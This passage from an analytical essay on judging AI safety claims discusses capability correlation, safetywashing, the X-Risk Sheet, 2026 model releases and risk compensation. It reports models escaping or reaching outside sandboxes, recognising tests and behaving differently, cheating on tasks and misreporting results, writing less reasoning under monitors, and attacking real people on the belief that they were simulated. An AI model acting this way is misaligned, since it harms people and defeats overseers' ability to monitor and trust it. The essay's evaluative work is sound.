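Correlation also ignores the size of the effect. Suppose each more capable model gets a higher safety score, from 91 percent for the weakest to 92 percent for the strongest. The correlation is 1, but nobody could present a one-point gain as a breakthrough, and a method that raised the score to 97 percent would stand out. A commenter on the researchers' post, nostalgebraist, raised this issue and suggested reporting how much the safety score varies between models. One of the researchers, adamk, agreed that this would have been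 a more natural way to put it.

Another commenter, shash42, made a more serious objection. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so a correlation between capability and safety may reflect how developers have trained models over time rather than a property of the benchmark. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative WMDP correlations would weaken or reverse, even with the same questions. A benchmark's creator could also deliberately lower the correlation by adding models with unusual safety training to the panel.

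In reply, adamk accepts that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models. He says they are a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow, and that they make most sense among models trained in similar ways. This answer is reasonable for someone who sets research priorities and regularly recalculates the correlations, but it is less helpful to someone who has only an old correlation and a new model.

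### Whether measurement can replace argument

Ren, Basart and colleagues also use their results to argue against relying on intuition to guide safety research. For most of the areas they test, they list "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against working on it, then use the correlation with capability to decide between them. Their best example is robustness to adversarial inputs. Some might argue that resisting such inputs is a special skill, others that a truly intelligent system would resist them automatically. Both arguments apply equally well to two tests of image classifiers, but the correlation with capability was 97.9 percent for the test using photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and −41.8 percent for the test using tiny changes calculated to fool a particular classifier. They conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding this research.

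In their post, adamk and colleagues object to abstract arguments that use many deductive steps to make claims about how deep learning behaves, but not to speculation that identifies possible problems. They also credit early theoretical work with the useful idea of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

A defender of alignment theory can reply that a benchmark's correlation with capability describes only that benchmark. MT-Bench measures whether people would like a chatbot's answers. People who worry that a future system will pursue the wrong goal never expected MT-Bench to detect this, so its 78.7 percent correlation with capability doesn't count against their worry. *Safetywashing* partly agrees, saying that if such problems persist as capabilities grow, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good reason to stop citing MT-Bench as a safety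 result, but a weaker reason to abandon the research area.

The study itself also relies on conceptual arguments. It leaves out the debate over hazardous knowledge on the grounds that a test that penalizes knowledge "obviously" has a negative correlation with capability. It also lists as dubious the argument that truthfulness (whether a statement matches the world) differs from honesty (whether it matches the speaker's belief). Less than a year later, several of the same researchers built MASK on that distinction and found that accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions as models grew.

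They could answer that the distinction proved useful only when somebody measured it, and that many equally plausible distinctions have not proved useful. That seems right, but nobody could have designed the measurement without the distinction. Desai and colleagues start from measurement and reach a similar position. When two bias tests disagree, one may be faulty or the two may define bias differently, and a correlation between their scores can't show which. Desai and colleagues ask benchmark developers to state precisely what they mean to measure before anyone tests whether the benchmark measures it.

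### A procedure for comparing models

Anyone comparing models should choose the panel before looking at the safety scores and write down the rule for including models. The panel should cover a wide range of capability and several developers, with one entry per model. Leaderboards often list the same model at several effort settings, and those entries are not independent evidence.

Model comparisons also need to account for release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date seemed to lower the factor's share to 59.6 percent, though the interval for the drop included zero. Comparing models released at about the same time controls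 for this trend and partly answers the objection that newer models have had more safety training.

Cost is now a weaker excuse for comparing only a few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2 percent of the full set. On models not used to select the questions, rankings from the short tests correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. New models may eventually require new questions.

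To adjust for capability, one can fit a line that predicts models' safety scores from their capability scores. The capability scores should come from tests that share no questions with the safety test but include the skills that matter for the safety test. Wang and colleagues adjusted their agent test scores using only two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they caution that these leave out planning and tool use.

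Suppose the line fitted to a panel of 30 models is predicted safety = 50 + 4 × capability score. A company's old model scores 3 on capability and 65 on safety, and its new model scores 5 on capability and 78 on safety.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 65 | 78 | 13 |
| Predicted from capability | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Remainder | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The company can truthfully say that the safety score rose by 13 points. We would expect 8 of those points from greater capability alone, so the other 5 are possible evidence of differential safety progress.

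The same adjustment helps when someone cites two safety tests as independent support for a claim. If the correlation between the tests is r, and their correlations with capability are p and q, the correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is:

(r − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is zero, because its numerator is 0.64 − (0.8 × 0.8). The tests agree only because both track capability, so the second adds no support for a claim about safety.

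A positive remainder can come from better safety training, but also from a model that refuses everything, fails at harmful tasks out of incompetence, or writes in a style that the grader favors. Reading a sample of answers can reveal all three. Evaluators can also calculate the score of a program that always gives the same answer, and repeat the comparison with a test of the same property in a different format. If the remainder appears in a multiple-choice test but not in free conversation, the company has probably improved something narrower than its claim suggests.

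*The remainder should be reported with its uncertainty.* In the example, suppose the other models typically fall 6 points above or below the line. A remainder of 5 is then within the ordinary variation between models, and the panel doesn't show that the company's safety work had any effect. Running each model several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so their intervals don't include variation between runs. Repeating the calculation with each developer left out in turn shows whether the result depends on one company's models. If removing one developer changes the sign of the remainder, the data can't support a ranking.

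## Reading safety claims in papers, grant proposals and model releases

Most people encounter safety claims in documents written to publish a result, win a grant or launch a product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues describe three ways such documents present capability work as safety work.

"Safetywashing" describes three ways that capability work gets presented as safety work. The first is what it calls "safety by association." Readers tend to treat papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research, even if a paper is only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities work. Second, for public relations, companies report safety scores that track capability, especially when the public or regulators are pressing them to look responsible. Third, researchers who want money from safety funders have a reason to describe capability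 work in safety terms.

All three routes are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't count how often any of them occurs.

### Who decides that a paper is about safety

Studies that classify safety research give some idea of how flexible the label is. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted papers relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It found 80 published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted "safety and reliability" papers, a broader category that includes work on bias. It found 1,178 among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, or about one in eight.

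The second study covers more institutions and a longer period, so the inclusion rule explains only part of the difference. To isolate the rule's effect, suppose a company publishes 1,000 papers. Forty concern large-scale misuse or accidents, another 90 concern bias, privacy or everyday reliability, and another 120 only mention safety in their summaries. Safety research is then 4, 13 or 25 percent of the company's output, depending on which of these groups the rule counts. A company that announces such a percentage should publish the rule with it.

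Neither study was designed to measure whether the papers reduced harm, or whether famous names made raters more likely to label a paper safety research. Blind rating could test the effect of names. If raters call 150 of 200 papers safety research when they see the authors' names, and other raters call only 110 of the same papers safety research without seeing the names, the names account for 40 of the labels.

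Grant applications are harder to study because funders rarely publish the ones they reject. But a funder can compare a proposal with the applicant's conference paper on the same method. If the paper reports only accuracy and training cost, and the safety argument appears only in the proposal, the funder should ask what result would support that argument.

Someone's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Waymo employees wrote the study of the company's crash record, for example, but the study's injury counts are still good evidence. A researcher with no stake in the result can also mistake a capability gain for a safety gain.

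A company's motives matter more for judging what it leaves out than for judging what it reports. Suppose a new model and the old one are equally safe, and the company compares them on 20 noisy tests. By chance, the new model will look better on about 10. A press release could report only those 10, and every figure in it would be accurate. Readers can guard against this by requesting the results of all 20 tests and asking whether the company chose the tests before it saw the scores.

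### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in and attach to their safety papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

The form has no passing score. Its first part covers how the paper could lower risk. Researchers explain which hazards or failures the work affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a large loss of life. They also tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as dependence on reliable human judgment. In the second part, they explain how the work improves safety more than general capability and describe a way it could speed up capability instead.

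Here is a shortened version filled in for OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which rewarded each step of a mathematical solution. The answers are illustrative and do not come from its researchers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How could the work lower existential risk? | Models rewarded for reasoning that people approve of may be less likely to exploit their reward |
| Which failure does it address directly? | Reward exploitation, though the experiments didn't measure it |
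| What does it contribute indirectly? | About 800,000 step labels that other researchers can study |
| Does it depend on human reliability? | Yes, because people judged the steps |
| Does the safer method cost performance? | No, it performed better |
| Does it advance a task that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, mathematical reasoning |
| How could it speed up general capability? | By making models better at difficult problems that need many steps |
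| Does it improve safety more than capability? | Unknown, because the study measured only accuracy |

A reader would probably call this a safety paper after seeing only the first three answers, or a capabilities paper after seeing only the last three.

The sheet gives credit for indirect contributions because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika argue, accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. An operator may ignore a warning because the system gives too many false alarms, or a company may leave out a safety feature because it costs too much. Research that reduces false alarms or lowers the cost of safety features can prevent accidents without fixing any particular failure.

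This view of accidents is sound, but it makes it easy to find a way to connect research to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs or behavior. They say it can reveal hazards, reduce operators' exposure to them, add a layer of defense, reduce alarm fatigue and make inspections cheaper. Each of these effects is plausible, but a funder can't tell from the list how large any of them is.

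An online critic objected that the reasoning in the sheets is so abstract that one can find some way most AI papers would help, whether or not they actually do. As an example, the critic pointed to the argument in one forecasting paper's sheet that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence caused by AI. The critic had quit working on an AI forecasting platform after about two years because it didn't seem to matter for alignment. The critic also compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students adjust just before a deadline, and worried that frequent use would increase safetywashing by pressing researchers to claim a safety benefit when they had nothing to say.

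A researcher who worked for Hendrycks replied that people would exploit vagueness and social influence more easily than a specific form. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their paper helped with safety, and the critic would have had no written argument to challenge. A written answer also can't change with the audience, and researchers have to either admit that a paper advances capabilities or make an argument that others can attack. The researcher conceded that requiring the sheet for every conference paper would be worrying, and suggested limiting it to papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding.

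The reply is strongest on the capability questions, because a reviewer can check whether a method raises scores on ordinary tasks. It is weaker on how the work would lower risk, because reviewers can dispute a story about a future catastrophe but usually can't refute it. The sheet would be harder to game if each claimed benefit came with a measurement, a baseline and a result that would count against the claim. For the forecasting paper, that could mean naming a decision that better forecasts should change and checking whether officials who receive the forecasts decide differently.

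### Model releases in 2026

Claims in a model release are about a finished product, so they should be easier to check than predictions. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, described it as the company's best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures." In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use." Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures.

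According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind acknowledged that monitors are less able to catch misbehavior by Gemini 4 Argon than by its predecessors. OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors can use the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model.

| Statement | What the company measured | Baseline | Did only one thing change? |
|---|---|---|---|
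| Mythos Preview is the best-aligned Claude model | Behavior in many alignment tests and in pilot use | Earlier Claude models | No, capability rose sharply too |
| Fable 5 is safe for general use | How often its safeguards step in (under 5 percent of sessions) | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards | Nearly, because both use the same underlying model |
| Sonnet 5 is better aligned on most measures | Adherence to written principles, resistance to misuse, risky actions and others | Sonnet 4.6 | No, it is a new model |
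| Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor | Monitorability | Earlier Gemini models | No, it is a new model |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Monitorability of written reasoning | Earlier OpenAI models | No, it is a new model |

The last two statements count against the simplest version of the public-relations explanation, in which companies publish only flattering results. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which a company prefers to disclose a problem itself because a government institute tests some of the same models before release and might find it.

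The statement about Sonnet 5 is useful because it compares the model with one named earlier model and includes what got worse. Sonnet 5 was slightly more vulnerable to harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it, and more inclined to discourage or lecture users. A business that lets its customers write the model's instructions might reasonably care more about the first regression than about the improvements.

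Fable 5 comes closest to a fixed-model comparison. Its safeguards pass queries on certain dangerous subjects to a less capable model. But the share of sessions in which this happens includes harmless requests, and doesn't show how many harmful ones get through. Whether the release counts as a safety gain also depends on the baseline. Suppose users ask for help with 2,000 serious cyberattacks a month and the safeguards stop 95 percent of the requests. Fable 5 then helps with 100 attacks, compared with 2,000 if it had no safeguards. But if Anthropic had kept the model private, as it had largely done with Mythos Preview, the model would have helped with none.

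Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's overall risk separately from its alignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the model the best-aligned the company has released, yet rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models." Both can be true because a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Better alignment reduces attempts, but Mythos Preview was also better at getting around restrictions, and people used it with less supervision.

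Results for a later model show that these two factors can move in opposite directions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ability by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest one, Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

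Suppose that monitors would miss the same shares of the actions in Anthropic's scenarios, taking 15 percent for both older models.

| Model | Actions outside the sandbox, per 1,000 scenarios | Share missed | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 390 | 15% | 59 |
| Opus 5.5 | 33 | 15% | 5 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 31 | 45% | 14 |

Mythos 5.2 is then much safer than Mythos 5 but nearly three times as risky as Opus 5.5, even though it acts outside the sandbox slightly less often than Opus 5.5. These figures are not real accident rates. The two tests used different sandboxes, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45 percent also excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

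Even a separate estimate of total risk can leave out some risks. Anthropic's April estimate covers harmful actions that the model takes on its own, mainly inside the company. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It also excludes use outside the company, because few customers had access. The system card discusses weapons risks separately.

The rating can also change even if a model's alignment test scores stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests were disclosed. Someone who relied on the April rating should therefore have checked whether later evidence had changed it.

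Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but thinks the company's risk ratings come down to "vibes." He asks what score on the biology tests would have moved the model into a higher risk category. Unless a company states such a score in advance, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence determined the rating or the company chose the rating to fit a decision it had already made.

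### When a model recognizes the test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. Greater capability can undermine that assumption, because a more capable model is better at noticing small inconsistencies. This skill helps it find errors in a contract or a program, but it can also help it recognize a safety test, for example by noticing that the company's emails are invented or that a password is implausibly easy to find.

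AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the wider trend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. In its own tests, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Help Net Security, the company says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

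A model can consider that it may be in a test and then carry on as usual, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently. Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal activity in each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of a test is present. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic measures how common this awareness is but hardly estimates how much it changes behavior, or in which direction.

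The size of the effect matters because it determines how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful behavior. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent test runs. If every run is informative, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of harmful behavior is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs, and those runs reveal nothing about how it acts otherwise, only 40 informative runs remain. At the same confidence level, the rate could then be as high as about 7 percent. The correct upper limit may be anywhere between these two figures, and running more tests of the same kind won't show where.

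A model's belief that it is in a test or simulation may go along with worse behavior as well as better. In the anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, awareness of a test made covert actions less likely. But in July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

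Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either could produce lower rates of bad behavior in tests, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes only how much a situation looks like a test.

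In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement between models | 23 points | 46 points |

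Telling the models that the task was a test would have made the improvement look twice as large. The newer model still cheated less than the older one without being told, so some of the improvement may be real, although the newer model may also have recognized the test on its own. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws.

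The same post shows why reading transcripts isn't a complete safeguard. When the automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first assumed the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Watching a model can also change the evidence it leaves. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was present.

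Developers can use paired tests like peralice's across many tasks and compare test results with what monitors find in everyday use. They can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognizing a test, as in the experiments in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. If bad behavior then rises, the ordinary test result was too favorable. But this works only for activity that researchers have identified, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

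Until developers can measure well how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, good and bad test results deserve different treatment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, because a model that wrongly believes this in real use could harm people. Good behavior in a test the model has recognized is weaker evidence, because it could come from a model that behaves well everywhere or from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

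## Estimating whether the gain increases use or speeds up AI development

Even if reliable measurements show that a system does harm less often, total harm may not fall, because people may use a safer system more often or for riskier work, and the research that made it safer may lead to more powerful systems sooner. Both effects are hard to forecast, but we can work out how large they would have to be to cancel the gain.

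### Growth in use

If severity stays the same, total harm falls only when use grows by less than the factor by which the harm rate falls:

use after / use before < harm rate before / harm rate after

A method that cuts the harm rate to a quarter still reduces total harm if use triples, but not if use grows fivefold. If use of a product is already doubling every year, halving its harm rate keeps total harm below the old level for only one year.

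The severity of mistakes often changes too, because people give a more reliable system more important work. Suppose a writing assistant drafts 100,000 letters a year, and 1 in 100 contains a mistake that costs someone $200. A new version makes a quarter as many mistakes per document. Customers now use it for 150,000 letters a year, and also for 20,000 contracts, where a mistake costs $5,000.

| | Old version, letters | New version, letters | New version, contracts |
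|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,000 | 150,000 | 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1,000 | 375 | 50 |
| Cost per mistake | $200 | $200 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $75,000 | $250,000 |

Total harm rose from $200,000 to $325,000 even though use grew only 1.7-fold, well under the limit of four. When severity changes, total harm falls only if growth in use times growth in average severity is less than the factor by which the harm rate falls.

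### Invented citations in court filings

Courts provide one of the few public counts of a specific AI error over several years. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and some people cite those cases in filings without checking them. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 decisions around the end of May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December and estimated that about 90 percent of them dated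 from that year. That is about 640 decisions in 2025 and about 70 in all earlier years.

AI use in legal work also grew quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers found almost no signs of AI drafting in 2022, but by 2026 they found signs in over a third of the complaints they examined. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. These figures suggest that until 2025, use grew faster than any improvement in the models could offset.

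The number of new cases seems to have started falling in 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases, including 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the total large. If he is right about the cause, the error rate is now falling faster than use is growing.

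The data can't confirm this, because a case enters the database only if someone uses AI for a filing, the model invents something, nobody removes it, the court notices, and the court writes about it in a decision that Charlotin finds. A change in the count doesn't show which of these steps changed. Between the first and third quarters, the count fell by 19 percent. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by 20 percent in that time and nothing else changed, the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing fell by 32 percent. But if courts also became a quarter less likely to write about the problem, the rate fell by only 10 percent.

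The recent counts are also incomplete. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if cases are counted by decision date. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found over 230 older ones since then, raising the count for those years by a third. If the third quarter's count also grows by a third, it will reach about 500, and the decline since the first quarter may disappear.

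A British lawyer's tracker listed 76 suspected and confirmed UK cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The increase could reflect more errors or a more thorough search for them.

Measuring growth in use is just as difficult. Stanford HAI reports that one AI detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate against filings known to contain material invented by AI, but that estimate covers only a few courts.

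The database also gives every case the same weight. A warning for citing one nonexistent case counts as much as a May 2026 decision in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database doesn't count other mistakes, such as a weak argument that hurts the client without anyone noticing. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Some of these people may still be better off with an unreliable assistant than with none.

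Testing the tools themselves repeatedly would help fill the gap. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. If researchers ran the same test every year and vendors published query counts, anyone could check the break-even condition directly.

### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

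Developers can also respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that American drivers offset the benefits of required safety equipment by driving less carefully. Later studies mostly found a smaller offset.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe a "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A developer won't release an AI system that is very likely to cause a disaster, since the developer would suffer too. A partial safety improvement may make release worthwhile for the developer while it is still not worth the risk for everyone else.

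The valley can be expressed in numbers. A self-interested developer releases the system if the chance of disaster is below the developer's gain divided by its loss. Society benefits if that chance is below society's gain divided by society's loss. Suppose the developer would gain $2 billion from a release and lose $20 billion, everything it owns, in a disaster. It will accept any chance of disaster below 10 percent. If society would gain $10 billion and lose $1 trillion, it benefits only when the chance is below 1 percent.

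| Chance of disaster | Does the developer release? | Expected net effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | None |
| 5% | Yes | Loss of $40 billion |
| 0.5% | Yes | Gain of $5 billion |

Safety research that lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to 5 percent therefore makes society worse off, and further research that lowers it to 0.5 percent makes society better off. This assumes that the developer estimates the risk correctly, ignores losses to others and faces no regulator. It also assumes that the developer would otherwise have held the system back. If competition had already pushed it to release the system at 15 percent, lowering the chance to 5 percent would cut society's expected disaster losses from $150 billion to $50 billion.

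Developers also decide how fast to work. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is h × s², where s is the developer's speed and h is lower when its safety methods are better. Going 1 percent faster then raises the chance of an accident by about 2 percent of its current value. The developer keeps speeding up until the value of going another 1 percent faster, v, equals the extra expected loss. If an accident would cost the developer D, that happens when:

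v = 0.02 × accident risk × D, so accident risk = v / (0.02 × D)

In the result, the final risk depends on how much the developer still values extra speed, not on the quality of the safety methods. Better methods let the developer go faster.

For example, suppose D is $10 billion and v starts at $2 million, which gives an accident risk of 1 percent. New safety methods then cut h to a quarter of its value.

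| Value of another 1% of speed at the new speed | New speed (old speed = 1) | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't go any faster | 1 | 0.25% |
| $1 million | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| $2 million, as before | 2 | 1% |
| $3 million | 2.4 | 1.5% |

Total risk rises only if extra speed is worth more to the developer once it is already moving faster. This could happen in a close race where the first company to finish takes most of the market. If customers can't adopt new products any faster, or if the developer lacks the computing power to speed up, at least part of the safety gain remains. The model assumes that the developer knows the accident risk and can adjust its speed freely, so it can show when a full offset is possible but not how common that is.

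An outsider can look for an offset by checking whether the developer shortened its tests, loosened its monitoring or gave the system more access after adopting the method. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was better aligned than earlier models, but people used it with less supervision.

### The dispute over RLHF

Safety research can also speed up the whole field. People have argued longest about RLHF, the training on human preferences that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Critics say it helped ChatGPT, and the investment that followed, arrive sooner.

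Paul Christiano, who led early RLHF work at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and says it gave researchers realistic failures to study and a working base for more ambitious alignment methods. He thinks that avoiding all safety work that makes AI more useful would rule out practical methods while delaying AI very little. But he doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as alignment progress, and asks for an argument that the research addresses an important failure.

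Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on the post. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also noted that some researchers had defended their RLHF work by saying both that others would do it anyway and that it made a real difference.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily, it was built for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed soon anyway, so the right measure was how much sooner investment came because of ChatGPT.

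Part of the dispute came from different definitions of investment. Habryka counted $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including spending inside large companies, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that scale. Another commenter guessed that the major companies' spending was closer to $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a much larger share. They still disagreed about how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka said 8 to 16, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward general AI and to intensify the race between Microsoft and Google.

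These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF caused half of the effect Habryka describes, it brought powerful AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. If it caused a tenth of the effect Christiano describes, which would fit his view that another method would have worked nearly as well, it did so by less than three days.

Habryka later cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023, as a kind of natural experiment. Sydney threatened and insulted some users, and according to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Sydney is weak evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, because it is one rushed product and the account of its training was a guess.

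### Whether small early speedups grow

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that even small speedups are dangerous. It says that early progress in a technology looks exponential, so a small push now can bring a catastrophe much closer. Small contributions to capabilities would also add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. And because companies and investors reward capability work far more than alignment work, researchers will too easily find reasons to advance capabilities. Conjecture therefore asks for overwhelming evidence before anyone deliberately does so for the sake of alignment.

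Several commenters on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objected to its mathematics. If capability doubles every year, an advance that suddenly raises it by 5 percent puts the field about 26 days ahead (log₂ 1.05 = 0.07 years). Every later milestone then arrives 26 days sooner, whether the advance came ten years before the milestone or one, even though the absolute difference in capability keeps growing. They also pointed out that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph was equal to a third or more of the time remaining.

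Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. One commenter suggested that the argument might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose capability grows in proportion to its own square and would therefore become infinite on a particular date. A 5 percent increase in capability ten years before that date brings it forward by 5.7 months (10 − 10/1.05 = 0.48 years), while the same increase one year before brings it forward by only 17 days. Conjecture's conclusion therefore depends on a growth pattern that its post doesn't establish. Its argument that small contributions add up doesn't depend on that pattern, because many gains of 26 days would still make a large difference.

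Christiano's strongest reply is that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people realize they can do. Progress would then jump when people noticed. One comment gives a numerical example in which making AI look better one year sooner brings powerful AI forward by only half a year, so we lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a later year is twice as useful for safety, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones, the two effects cancel.

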